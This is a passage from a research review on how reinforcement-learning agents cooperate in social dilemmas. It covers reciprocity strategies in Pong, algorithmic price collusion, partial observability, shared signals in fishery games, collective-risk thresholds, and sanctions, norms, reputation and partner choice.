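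"With itself" is a strategy's score when both players use it. Safety is the strategy's score against a defector minus a defector's score against another defector, so 0 means no exploitation. Incentive is how much more a partner scores by always cooperating with the strategy than by always defecting.

| Strategy | Ordinary: with itself | Ordinary: safety | Ordinary: incentive | Risky: with itself | Risky: safety | Risky: incentive |
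|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. With risky losses, CCC's safety score fell from −4.6 to −12.2, and a partner earned more by defecting against it than by cooperating. The safety score for amTFT rose from −5.2 to −3.1, and its incentive score hardly changed.

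CCC fails because the game is too short. A defector scores about 12 times per game against a pure cooperator. In the risky version, a player's first loss comes, on average, with the tenth point scored against it, so a CCC agent may not detect the defection until the game is nearly over. An amTFT agent can react as soon as its partner plays to score, because it estimates the expected gain in advance. CCC should catch up in a long enough game, since its guarantees apply to the long run.

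The apparent improvement in amTFT's safety is probably not meaningful. Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier measured its safety at −1 in ordinary Pong, using the same 18 pairs of trained agents, so the score seems to vary widely between tournaments. The fall in amTFT's score with itself, from −1.6 to −3.6, may matter more, because it brings two amTFT agents more than halfway to the score for mutual defection. Rare, large losses make the simulated rewards noisier, and Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the agent then needs many more simulations, so two amTFT agents were probably mistaking each other's cooperation for defection.

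Nothing in Pong is hidden, so this comparison measures what an agent loses by ignoring actions it could have seen. It provides little evidence about which method is better when an agent can't see its partner's actions, and amTFT may be impossible to use in that case.

### False accusation and slow detection

An agent that retaliates on weak evidence will punish cooperators, but waiting for strong evidence lets defectors exploit it for longer. Suppose an agent misreads one move in five. If it retaliates after every apparent defection, it wrongly punishes a cooperator in 20 per cent of rounds. If it reviews ten rounds at a time and retaliates only after six or more apparent defections, it wrongly punishes a cooperator in 0.6 per cent of reviews and still catches a constant defector in 97 per cent. By the time of the first review, however, the defector has earned 4 in each of the ten rounds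 while the agent has earned nothing.

Discounting limits how long an agent can usefully wait before judging its partner. Wolitzky puts the longest useful review at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, or 100 rounds at $\gamma = 0.99$, because a punishment that comes much later hardly affects the partner's decision now. In CCC, the threshold for punishment depends on a chosen percentile and on $\alpha$. With the 10th percentile, one cooperative game in ten is below that mark at any given moment, and $\alpha$ lowers the threshold slightly to spare some of these games from punishment.

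A fixed review ignores information, because three apparent defections in a row are already evidence about the partner. Bayesian inference uses each signal as it arrives. For the agent that misreads one move in five, every apparent defection multiplies the odds that its partner is a constant defector by four, and every apparent cooperation divides them by four. If it initially believes that one partner in ten is a defector, three apparent defections in a row raise the probability that this partner is a defector to about 88 per cent. Peysakhovich and Lerer considered this approach ideal but often too hard to compute.

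*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that infers whether its partner is selfish, altruistic or another reciprocator. It often identified selfish partners within a few interactions but took longer to distinguish altruists from reciprocators, since both start by cooperating. Identifying selfish partners first suits conditional cooperation, because mistaking an altruist for a reciprocator does little harm. However, the players observed their own partners' actions, so the agent may be slower to identify partners whose actions are hidden.

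### Pricing algorithms

Sellers that set prices by reinforcement learning face a similar game. Two sellers cooperate with each other, at their customers' expense, when both keep prices high, and a seller defects when it undercuts the other. Researchers have repeatedly found that simple learners arrive at high prices, and that after one seller cuts its price, the other cuts too before both return to the old level, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

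*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tested whether the agents' learned response to an unusual price works as punishment. The response followed any unusual price, including a rise that would have benefited both sellers. When the agents faced an opponent that really did punish undercutting, they undercut it anyway and accepted permanent retaliation. Their high prices therefore did not depend on the threat of retaliation, whereas cooperation in repeated-game theory does. A pattern of retaliation and recovery is not enough to show that agents have learned conditional cooperation. Researchers also have to check that the agents respond differently to helpful and harmful surprises, and that the prospect of punishment changes what they do.

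In most of this work, agents can see one another's prices. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that sellers in many business-to-business markets cannot, and leaves open whether seeing past prices makes collusion more or less likely. The answer matters for regulation. According to *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), the economists Brown and MacKay recommend banning algorithms that set prices in response to competitors' prices. Such a ban would remove the information agents need to retaliate, but it might do less against memoryless learners like those of Geng and colleagues, which cooperated without it.

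## What happens when agents cannot tell what state the world is in?

An agent can see every move its partner makes and still not know how much of a shared resource is left or which game it is playing. An agent without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone, so it has to respond the same way to any two states that produce the same observation.

When the plus-shaped patch in Harvest has three apples left, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should leave them if it has the patch to itself, but take them all if eleven others will share the regrowth. These two situations look identical when the others are out of view. Leaving the apples is better on average if the agent is alone more than about 24 per cent of the times it sees this view, but whichever response it learns will be wrong in one of the two situations.

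How often a given state lies behind an observation depends on what all the agents do. If the world spends a share $P(s)$ of its time in state $s$, and that state produces observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s)$, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{O(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} O(o \mid s')\,P(s')}.$$

When any agent changes its policy, $P(s)$ can change too. An agent that sees three apples may therefore need to respond differently later in training, even though the view and the rules of the game are the same. Weng and Lee's agents had a similar difficulty because their observations did not indicate how far training had progressed.

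### What memory can and cannot recover

Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, studied a task with one agent and two states, left and right. The agent earns 1 whenever it moves to the other state and loses 1 whenever it stays. If its sensor is useless and it has no memory, it can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0 on average. If it remembers its last action, it knows which state it is in, and it quickly learns to alternate and earn 1 at every step.

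A memoryless agent that explored very little did worse than one that acted at random. It chose one direction, got stuck with a reward of −1, learned to prefer the other direction and got stuck there too. This cycle depends on the assumption that the agent gathers unlimited experience between updates, so that the single reward for switching sides has almost no effect on the average.

Memory helped only partly in a harder task, in which an agent had to navigate a small grid but could sense only whether there was a wall directly east or west of it. Without memory, it earned about a tenth of the average reward of an agent with full sight. Remembering either its last action or its previous observation closed about half of the gap. The memoryless agent also did best with more exploration and a lower discount factor than the sighted one. Barfuss and Mann point out that an agent with full sight always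 has an optimal policy with no randomness, whereas an agent that confuses states often needs to randomise.

Remembering the last action solves the two-state task because only the agent's own actions change the state. In a shared world, other agents also change it out of sight. Suppose a patch is either full or bare, and other agents have a 5 per cent chance of switching it at each step. An agent that last looked 20 steps ago can guess the patch's current state correctly only 56 per cent of the time. Memory also cannot recover anything that never reached the agent's sensors. How much memory helps depends on the environment, so researchers have to test whether each benchmark needs it.

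### Separate views and a shared goal

Planning for agents with separate views of the world is hard even when they all want the same thing. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied this difficulty for agents that share one reward but each receive their own observations. The planner knows the rules of the world completely and must decide whether any set of policies reaches a given total reward within a fixed number of steps.

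With two or more agents, this problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For one agent with a partial view, known methods take exponential time.

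Part of the difficulty is the number of policies. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations, and acts after each, can be in any of 2,046 situations. If it has two actions, it has $2^{2046}$ possible policies, a number with 616 digits. The planner also can't choose each agent's policy separately, because the best action for one agent depends on what the other may have seen and will therefore do. In the proof, the environment shows two agents one position each on a huge grid, and each agent has to name a tile for its position without knowing the other's. They avoid a penalty every time only if their policies contain the same consistent tiling of the whole grid.

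This result applies to exact solutions in the worst case, and some special cases are easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is NP-complete if the agents' movements and observations don't affect one another and their combined observations reveal the state.

### When ignorance of the game helps

Seeing less of the world can also help agents cooperate, because it can keep them from knowing when defecting would earn a higher reward. Suppose two agents play either the standard Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt in each round, with equal probability. In this Stag Hunt, each agent gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent mistakes one game for the other with probability $v$, which is between 0 and one half.

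Let the partner cooperate whatever it reads. An agent that reads "Prisoner's Dilemma" is right with probability $1-v$, in which case defecting gains 1. With probability $v$ the game is really a Stag Hunt, and defecting loses 2. The average gain from defecting is

$$(1-v)\cdot 1 + v\cdot(-2) = 1 - 3v.$$

From $v = 1/3$ upwards, an agent gains nothing by defecting when it reads the game as a "Prisoner's Dilemma". Defecting on a "Stag Hunt" reading always loses, since the average gain is $3v-2$. Cooperating on both readings is therefore an equilibrium from $v = 1/3$, and each agent receives 4, the average of 3 and 5. Agents that read the game perfectly average at most 3 in equilibrium, because they defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

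When the noise level $v$ is below one third, noise only lowers the agents' payoff. Their best equilibrium is still to follow their readings, cooperating when they read "Stag Hunt" and defecting when they read "Prisoner's Dilemma". But they now sometimes defect in a Stag Hunt by mistake, and the average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.56 at $v = 0.2$.

More noise makes the better equilibrium possible, but the agents still have to reach it. Between one third and about 0.42, three equilibria exist side by side, in which both agents always cooperate, both follow their readings, or both always defect. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every noise level. At $v = 1/2$ the readings are worthless, and the agents in effect play the average of the two games:

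| $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Greed, $T-R$ | Fear, $P-S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

An agent that cannot tell whether it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Stag Hunt no longer gains on average by defecting against a cooperator, but it still does better by defecting against a defector. It should therefore cooperate only if its partner is more than two thirds likely to do so. Constant cooperation can be an equilibrium only because defecting against a cooperator loses more in the Stag Hunt than it gains in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the loss were smaller than the gain, no noise level up to one half would make it an equilibrium.

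### What learning agents do with shared noise

Barfuss and Mann tested whether learners find the cooperative equilibrium. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 5 for mutual cooperation, 6 for exploiting a cooperator, −1 for being exploited and 0 for mutual defection. Their Stag Hunt is the same except that exploiting a cooperator pays 2. With these payoffs, the gain from defecting after a "Prisoner's Dilemma" reading is $1-4v$, so the threshold for $v$ is one quarter instead of one third.

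The agents use a form of Q-learning with softmax exploration and treat each reading as if it were the true state. Barfuss and Mann did not simulate individual rounds. They calculated the average update each agent would make if it could gather unlimited experience before changing its policy. Each update takes three steps:

1. Work out how often each state occurs under the agents' current policies, and from that the probability of each state given each observation.
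2. Average the reward and the estimated future value of each action over those states and over the other agent's behaviour.
3. Make actions with better-than-expected results more likely, and others less likely.

The Bayesian calculation describes what the agents' experience would amount to on average, but the agents do not carry it out themselves. In the two-state task, ordinary learners with batches of 1,024 samples followed the calculated path closely. However, the calculation leaves out the random variation that helped agents learn to cooperate in Barfuss and Meylahn's experiments, so real learners with small batches might behave differently in the two-game dilemma.

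Barfuss and Mann started the agents from 100 random pairs of policies at each noise level. Without noise, the agents always learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and most pairs learned to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, for an average reward of 2.5. As noise increased, that average fell to around 2. Above a critical level of noise, cooperating on both readings became stable and gave a reward of 5. Mutual defection, with a reward of 0, also remained stable, and some pairs still learned it. In a narrow range of noise, all three outcomes occurred.

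Learning also became much slower near the transition, probably because agents have little to learn from when their two actions are almost equally good, so they change their policies slowly. Against a partner that follows its reading, defecting on a "Prisoner's Dilemma" reading gains only $(1-2v)^2$ on average, which is 0.04 at $v = 0.4$. Barfuss and Mann suggest that designers could use the slowdown as a sign that a better outcome may be nearby.

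### One-sided ignorance

The benefit disappears when only one agent is uncertain about the state. When Barfuss and Mann added noise to only one agent's observations, low noise reduced that agent's reward and left the other's unchanged. With enough noise, the uninformed agent learned to cooperate whichever reading it got, while the informed agent kept defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the experiment's payoffs, the informed agent then averages 5.5 and the uninformed agent 2.

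The example with the standard Prisoner's Dilemma has the same pattern. These are the best equilibrium payoffs when each agent either sees the game perfectly or learns nothing about it:

| Who can tell the games apart | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Only A | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A earns more by finding out which game it is in, whether B is ignorant (4.5 instead of 4) or informed (3 instead of 2.5). Yet both agents are better off if neither finds out than if both do. The decision whether to find out is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, with ignorance as the cooperative choice. Barfuss and Mann similarly conclude that ignorance probably won't persist among competing agents unless an authority or the environment keeps the information from them.

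Extra information never hurts a lone rational decision-maker, who can ignore it. With several agents, it can hurt the agent who has it, because others may respond to what that agent knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a player who moves second and is worse off for having seen the first player's move. The paper also proves that almost any game can be changed to give a player more information but a lower payoff, unless the allowed changes are restricted.

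### Harvesting with a coarse view

Barfuss and Mann also found that a single agent can benefit slightly from seeing less. The agent harvested a resource with six to nine possible stock levels, and at each step it could take nothing, a little or a lot. A large harvest gave a larger immediate reward than a small one, but the reward for any harvest was cut to a tenth if the stock was at its lowest level before or after it. They compared an agent that saw the exact stock level with agents that could not tell some neighbouring levels apart.

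In most cases the coarser view made learning roughly 10 per cent faster but lowered the final reward. A few views of intermediate detail raised the reward by about 1 per cent. This is possible because extra information is only guaranteed not to hurt a lone decision-maker if it already makes the best use of what it sees, which a learning agent may not. The agents also learned with a discount factor of 0.9, while Barfuss and Mann scored them on average reward without discounting. The views that raised the reward made an agent act as if it were more patient than it was.

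Only one agent uses the resource, so this result doesn't show that limited observation prevents overuse of a shared one. Coarse observations might even worsen overuse by hiding the point at which the stock needs time to recover.

### A signal that carries no information

Agents that can't see the state of a shared resource may still use it better if they all see the same unrelated signal. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) trained groups of 2 to 64 agents in a model of a fishery. At each step, every agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Each unit of effort catches more when the stock is larger, and the remaining fish then reproduce. An agent sees only its own last effort and catch. In one condition, it also sees a counter that runs through a fixed cycle of numbers, starts at a random point in each episode, and has nothing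 to do with the fish.

Adding the counter raised the group's total catch by 258 per cent on average. Cases in which the fishery collapsed early without the counter inflate that average, and the gain was less than 10 per cent where fish were plentiful. The counter also widened the range of conditions in which the fishery survived by 46 per cent on average.

The agents used the counter to take turns. In one group of four, two agents fished on odd numbers and the other two on even numbers. Without the counter, all four fished at every step with about 40 per cent effort. In a group of two whose counter cycled through three numbers, the agents took turns fishing on the first two numbers and both rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. Danassis and colleagues proved that a single owner who could see the stock would also do best by switching between full effort and none.

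The main obstacle here may be that an agent cannot tell when the others will fish, rather than that the stock is hidden. In this model, an agent that has just fished can usually infer the earlier stock from its catch per unit of effort. It could alternate by remembering its own last effort, like the agent in the two-state task, but that would not tell it whose turn it is. The counter gives the agents a common schedule but doesn't reduce what an agent gains by fishing out of turn, so the improvement probably comes from better coordination rather than a weaker temptation to defect.

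The length of the cycle did not have to match the number of agents. With 32 agents, cycles of 16 to 48 numbers all helped, and the longest helped most. But agents learned more slowly with the counter when fish were abundant, and those trained with a different algorithm, DDPG, depleted the fishery with or without it.

### Not knowing when a resource will collapse

Hiding a collapse threshold usually makes cooperation harder. In a group of eight, for example, each member has 1 and can give up 0.1 to help prevent a disaster. If at least $M$ members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, each loses 1 with probability $r$. Contributing is worthwhile for a member when $r$ times the chance that their contribution brings the number of contributors up to $M$ is greater than 0.1.

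If everyone knows that $M = 4$ and three others contribute, a fourth contribution is certain to make the difference, so it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1. If $M$ is instead equally likely to be any number from 0 to 8, one more contribution makes the difference with probability 1/9, however many others contribute, and is worthwhile only at a risk above 0.9. At a risk of 0.8, each member therefore does better by withholding, even though each would keep 0.9 if everyone contributed and only 0.29 on average if nobody did. Agents in the two-game example could not tell when defection was worthwhile, whereas here they cannot tell when cooperation is.

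Uncertainty can also break down cooperation among people. The experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when the consequences of crossing it were uncertain. When the location of the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* predicts a dividing line between small uncertainty, which groups can handle, and large uncertainty, which they can't, and behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that line. A warning system must therefore be precise. In the 2025 experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a warning accurate to within 10 per cent of the threshold helped groups cooperate, though not reliably, and one accurate to within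 30 per cent did not help.

Uncertainty about the amount of a resource can also lead to overuse. In earlier experiments summarised in *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015), the less certain people were about the size of a resource, the more they overestimated it and the more they took. Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025) studied 83 pairs of players in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, and reported that uncertainty about the resource predicted how much people took, but uncertainty about the partner did not.

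*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports a counterexample, in which 256 Colombian fishers played a fishing game in groups of four. In some groups, a climate event could sharply reduce the fish's reproduction whenever the stock was below 28. The fishers took less fish whether the event was certain, had a 50 per cent chance, or had an unknown chance, and cooperation did not break down in any of these conditions. This is less surprising given that the threshold was always 28 and only the event was uncertain. The players could also talk to each other, which most learning agents cannot.

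If hidden thresholds are the problem, agents might pay to discover them. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) modelled this in the eight-member game above, with a population whose members imitate successful strategies instead of learning by reinforcement. When information cost a tenth as much as a contribution, groups avoided disaster more often at almost every level of risk. When it cost as much as a contribution, they did worse than when no information was for sale. The paper also proves that knowing the threshold is never worth more to an individual than the cost of contributing.

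When members who bought information shared it, groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk, because one informed member could guide the rest. But sharing also tempted members to wait for someone else to buy. At low risk, buyers earned less than those who relied on them. On a network where members passed information along, random errors did little damage, but false reports that no contributions were needed did a lot. Those reports spread farther when fewer members bought the information themselves.

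## Do punishment, reputation and influence restore cooperation or undermine it?

On Weng and Lee's grid, an agent could punish a defecting neighbour only by defecting against its three other neighbours as well. Agents in a group do better if they can respond to one agent at a time, for example by sanctioning a defector, remembering what they saw it do to others, leaving it for another partner, or trying to steer its behaviour. Each response starts a social feedback loop, and whether the loop helps depends largely on how well the agents can tell who deserves the response.

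### What a sanction does to the payoffs

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 1 whatever the partner does. Suppose a sanction costs its target $F$, and an agent receives one with probability $h$ after defecting and $m$ after cooperating. Cooperating is then better when

$$F\,(h-m) > 1.$$

A fine that falls equally on cooperators and defectors has no effect on the choice between them, however large it is. With a fine of 3, the probability of being sanctioned after defecting must exceed the probability after cooperating by at least one third. The penalty beam that Hughes and colleagues used in Cleanup and Harvest takes 50 from the reward of the agent it hits, so a difference of 10 percentage points would offset a gain of five apples.

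An agent can sanction correctly only if it sees the offence or some trace of it and connects it with the right agent. It also has to give up some of its own reward. Take the five-agent game in which each cooperator gives up 1 to give the others 3 in total, or 0.75 each. Suppose that the punisher gives up 1 to impose a sanction, which makes a defector cooperate for one round. The punisher gets back only 0.75, while the three bystanders get 0.75 each without giving up anything. If the effect lasts two rounds, the punisher gains 0.5 overall, but it would gain 1.5 if another agent did the sanctioning. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which agents can cooperate in the original game and still leave the sanctioning to others.

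Punishing defectors raises the same problem again, since somebody then has to punish the agents that don't punish defectors. The designer can instead reward agents for punishing, or let punishers gain a reputation that brings them better partners. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested both with groups of five deep Q-learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each punishment reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. In one version, an agent got 7 back for punishing a defector, for a net loss of 3. In the other, it got 12 back, for a net gain of 2. Agents got nothing back for punishing a cooperator.

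One study compared direct punishment, in which the two players judge each other, with third-party punishment, in which two uninvolved agents judge one player each. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both produced the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. But groups that used only direct punishment earned the most reward in total. The reward that agents give up to enforce more cooperation can therefore exceed what they gain from it.

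Exploration caused some of that loss. The agents always made at least a fifth of their punishment decisions at random, so a cooperator faced at least a 10 per cent chance of punishment each time another agent judged it. Each judgement of a cooperator therefore reduced the pair's combined reward by at least 1.3 on average. Groups that used both kinds of punishment made twice as many judgements, which may explain why they earned less despite cooperating more, but not why groups that used only third-party punishment also earned less than those that used only direct punishment.

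### How mistaken sanctions start feuds

A wrongly punished agent may hit back, and the first punisher may then retaliate too, as two tit-for-tat players do after a misread move. If each sanction provokes a reprisal with probability $\rho$, one mistaken sanction starts a chain that averages $1/(1-\rho)$ sanctions, which is two when $\rho$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Each hit from the penalty beam in Harvest lowers the two agents' combined reward by 51, so ten hits cancel the reward from 510 apples.

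A larger group can make the feud worse. Suppose the target retaliates half the time, and each of three bystanders who missed the original offence punishes the punisher one time in five. Each sanction then provokes 1.1 more on average, and the feud can keep growing. To prevent this, bystanders need to know what happened before the sanction, which is harder to see than the sanction.

Dasgupta and Musolesi mention retaliation as a risk, but their agents could not have learned to retaliate against agents that had punished them. When an agent chose whether to punish, its network received only the two players' last moves in the game, with no record of who had punished whom. The experiment therefore includes the direct losses from mistaken punishment but not the losses from revenge.

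### Learning a norm from public sanctions

Mistaken sanctions can also spread without revenge if agents learn from them what the group disapproves of. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn norms in this way. The loop has four steps:

1. Whenever an agent is close enough to zap another with a beam, a public record stores what it saw and whether it fired.
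2. Every agent uses the whole record to train its own classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what it sees.
3. An agent receives an intrinsic reward of $+\alpha$ when it punishes behaviour that its classifier expects the group to punish, and $-\beta$ when it punishes anything else. It receives nothing for holding fire.
4. The sanctions change what other agents do, and they also enter the record.

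The intrinsic reward deals with shirking by giving agents an incentive to enforce. The method needs a lot of public information, but not other agents' rewards or policies. Agents also need to recognise past behaviour, and the games make this easy by colouring each agent according to its most recent work. A grey agent has usually been eating without working.

In one game, Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and a colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would benefit from agreeing on a colour, but planting takes time away from eating. In the other game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind.

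Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups of ordinary learners. In the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average. Agents with the classifier zapped each other about as often as ordinary learners did in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and why, rather than from less punishment.

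The loop amplifies whatever pattern of sanctions happens to appear early in training, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. The method therefore helps agents agree on a norm but does not ensure that the norm is a good one. The record also treats every unused chance to punish as approval, so an agent that is too busy eating to enforce a norm is counted as opposing it.

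When agents learned only from sanctions they saw themselves, they did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. A more serious problem was that cooperation broke down after early success when the classifiers kept learning throughout training. Group reward rose sharply and then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by freezing the classifiers after 50 million steps.

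They suggest two possible causes. Once free-riding becomes rare, a classifier sees few examples of it and may forget that the group punishes it. Or exploratory zaps may keep hitting cooperators, and the classifiers may learn to recommend punishing them. Mistaken sanctions would then lead to more mistaken sanctions, even with no agent seeking revenge. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Freezing the classifiers helps with both problems, but it prevents them from learning a better norm later.

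### Why an arbitrary rule can help

Agents also need practice to punish accurately, because they have to notice an offence, approach the offender and aim. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) fixed the rules in advance, which separated this skill from the problem of agreeing on a norm. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 each. One of 24 colours was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, each further berry it ate was worth only 1. The delay made it hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

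In some groups, eating the poisonous berry broke a taboo and marked the agent by changing its colour in the other agents' views, but not in its own. Hitting an agent with the beam reduced the shooter's reward by 20 and the target's by 35. If the target was marked, the shooter also received 35, for a net gain of 15. A shooter therefore gained on average only if more than 57 per cent of the agents it hit were marked. Every hit lowered the group's total reward, by 20 if the target was marked and by 55 if it was not.

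Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. Under the taboo, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berry. Compliance depended on reliable enforcement because an agent could not see its own mark and learned of the rule only through punishment.

A third set of groups had a second taboo, against a harmless berry. These agents broke more rules than the one-taboo groups at first but fewer later, and they spent less time poisoned. Some one-taboo groups relapsed into often punishing the innocent, but none of the two-taboo groups did. The early practice at punishing seems to have made enforcement more stable. Extra practice late in training can't explain the difference, because by then the two-taboo groups had fewer offences to punish.

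The second taboo had a smaller effect on total reward. In the 2020 experiments, it raised total reward only in the middle of training, because the group also lost reward by punishing harmless behaviour. In a later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues report that the second taboo raised total reward overall. They explain that agents can apply the skill of punishing to any rule, but have to learn to comply with each rule separately.

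Berries were plentiful in this game, so agents had no shared resource to protect and were not in a social dilemma. The results show how a group can learn to enforce a given rule, but not that extra rules would stop agents from overusing a common resource. The design also discourages feuds, because punishing someone does not mark the punisher, and an agent that retaliates against an unmarked agent loses 20 reward.

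### What third parties can add

An agent can avoid much of the burden of enforcement by learning how others behave before it deals with them. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026), 30 Q-learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. In each round, every agent chose a partner, who could not refuse, and a randomly chosen third agent watched each game. Each agent remembered only the last move it had seen each other agent make, whether it was playing or observing at the time.

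Reputation supports cooperation here because an agent that sees another cooperate becomes more likely to choose it as a partner and to cooperate with it. If the agent sees the other defect, it can choose a different partner or defect when they meet. As more agents respond this way, defection earns less and more agents learn to cooperate. A chosen partner cannot refuse, however, so a defector can still choose an agent that always cooperates. Cooperation therefore depends on enough agents learning to play tit-for-tat based on what they remember.

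With one observer per game, more than 90 per cent of games eventually ended in mutual cooperation. Without observers, the share was below 20 per cent when only the choosing agent learned from its choice of partner, and a little over 40 per cent when both agents learned from that choice. The 40 per cent figure is the fairer comparison because both agents also learned in the version with observers.

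Mutual cooperation started to take over after about 12,500 episodes. Until then, exploitation was about as common, because many agents that had learned to find unconditional cooperators exploited them. Tit-for-tat players then became more numerous, which made exploitation less rewarding.

Observation only doubled the number of other agents' moves that an agent saw. On average, an agent played about two games per round and watched about one, in which it saw two moves. But observation also showed agents how unfamiliar agents behaved, whereas agents that relied on their own experience kept returning to the same partners. They chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 for agents in groups with observers.

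A rough calculation also helps explain the effect of group size. In a group of $n$ agents, one agent watches a particular other agent about $2/(n-2)$ times per round:

| Agents | Observers per game | Rounds between sightings of a given agent | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 14 | over 90% |
| 50 | 1 | 24 | about 85% |
| 50 | 2 | 12 | over 90% |

If agents change their policies between sightings, a remembered move may no longer predict what they will do. More observers keep the record fresher.

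Higher exploration or learning rates sped up learning but kept mutual cooperation below 80 per cent. Leung and colleagues found that these settings led more agents to cooperate unconditionally, which left the group less able to resist defectors. With lower exploration, cooperation didn't begin to grow until about episode 25,000.

A record of last moves can also be unfair. If a tit-for-tat player defects against a known defector, the observer remembers the defection but not the reason. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe the same weakness in image scoring, which raises an agent's reputation when it cooperates and lowers it when it defects. Their scheme adds 2 points for punishing a defector and subtracts 3 for punishing a cooperator, so an agent can respond to defection without damaging its reputation. But under those rules, two agents that defect and then punish each other each gain 1 point per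 round, the same as two agents that cooperate and don't punish.

Dasgupta and Musolesi found that giving agents reputations was not enough by itself to produce cooperation. They cite a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which Q-learners with a central reputation system settled into inefficient outcomes. Leung and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that cooperation appears when agents share a norm for assigning reputations. These accounts can both be true if agents often fail to agree on how to respond to a good reputation.

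Agents could not receive false information in either experiment. Observers always saw the moves correctly, and Dasgupta and Musolesi assumed that gossip was complete and honest. Neither result therefore shows how much misidentification a reputation system can tolerate.

### Leaving a bad partner

Agents can cooperate without third-party information if they can leave their partners. In Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), *Defection at First Sight*, 20 Q-learners played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4. After each round, either player could end the partnership, and the program then paired both at random with other available agents. Agents knew nothing about a new partner, but could learn one policy for the first meeting and another for later rounds.

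The agents learned to defect when they first met a partner and usually to stay with that partner. In later rounds they mostly cooperated, either unconditionally or by tit-for-tat, and many left partners that defected. Mutual cooperation reached about 75 per cent after 5 million episodes of 20 rounds each. When the program assigned partners at random and agents could not choose whether to stay, they quickly learned to defect.

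Defecting at the first meeting with a new partner protects later cooperation. If everyone cooperated with strangers, an agent could defect, leave and repeat this with a new partner, earning a payoff of 5 in every round. Some agents did learn to leave a partner that had cooperated at the first meeting, which let them take the reward and avoid retaliation. When strangers expect defection from each other, an agent earns less at the start of a new partnership, so an established one is worth keeping. Researchers call this initial defection a hazing period.

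At these payoffs, one round of hazing isn't quite enough to deter agents from defecting and leaving. If everyone defected once and then always cooperated, an agent that defected twice and left would earn 1 and then 5, an average of 3 per round. An agent that stayed and cooperated would average 2.9 over 20 rounds. With the standard temptation of 4, the agent that left would average only 2.5. Russell and colleagues note that, in the two-player game with a fixed restart rule, no cooperative equilibrium exists for sequences of two rounds.

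The mixture of strategies in the population helps cooperation because some agents must be hard to exploit and others must forgive. A tit-for-tat player answers the opening defection with another, so an agent that planned to exploit its partner in the second round gets a payoff of 1 instead of 5. But two tit-for-tat players would answer each other's defections forever, and an unconditional cooperator can end the cycle.

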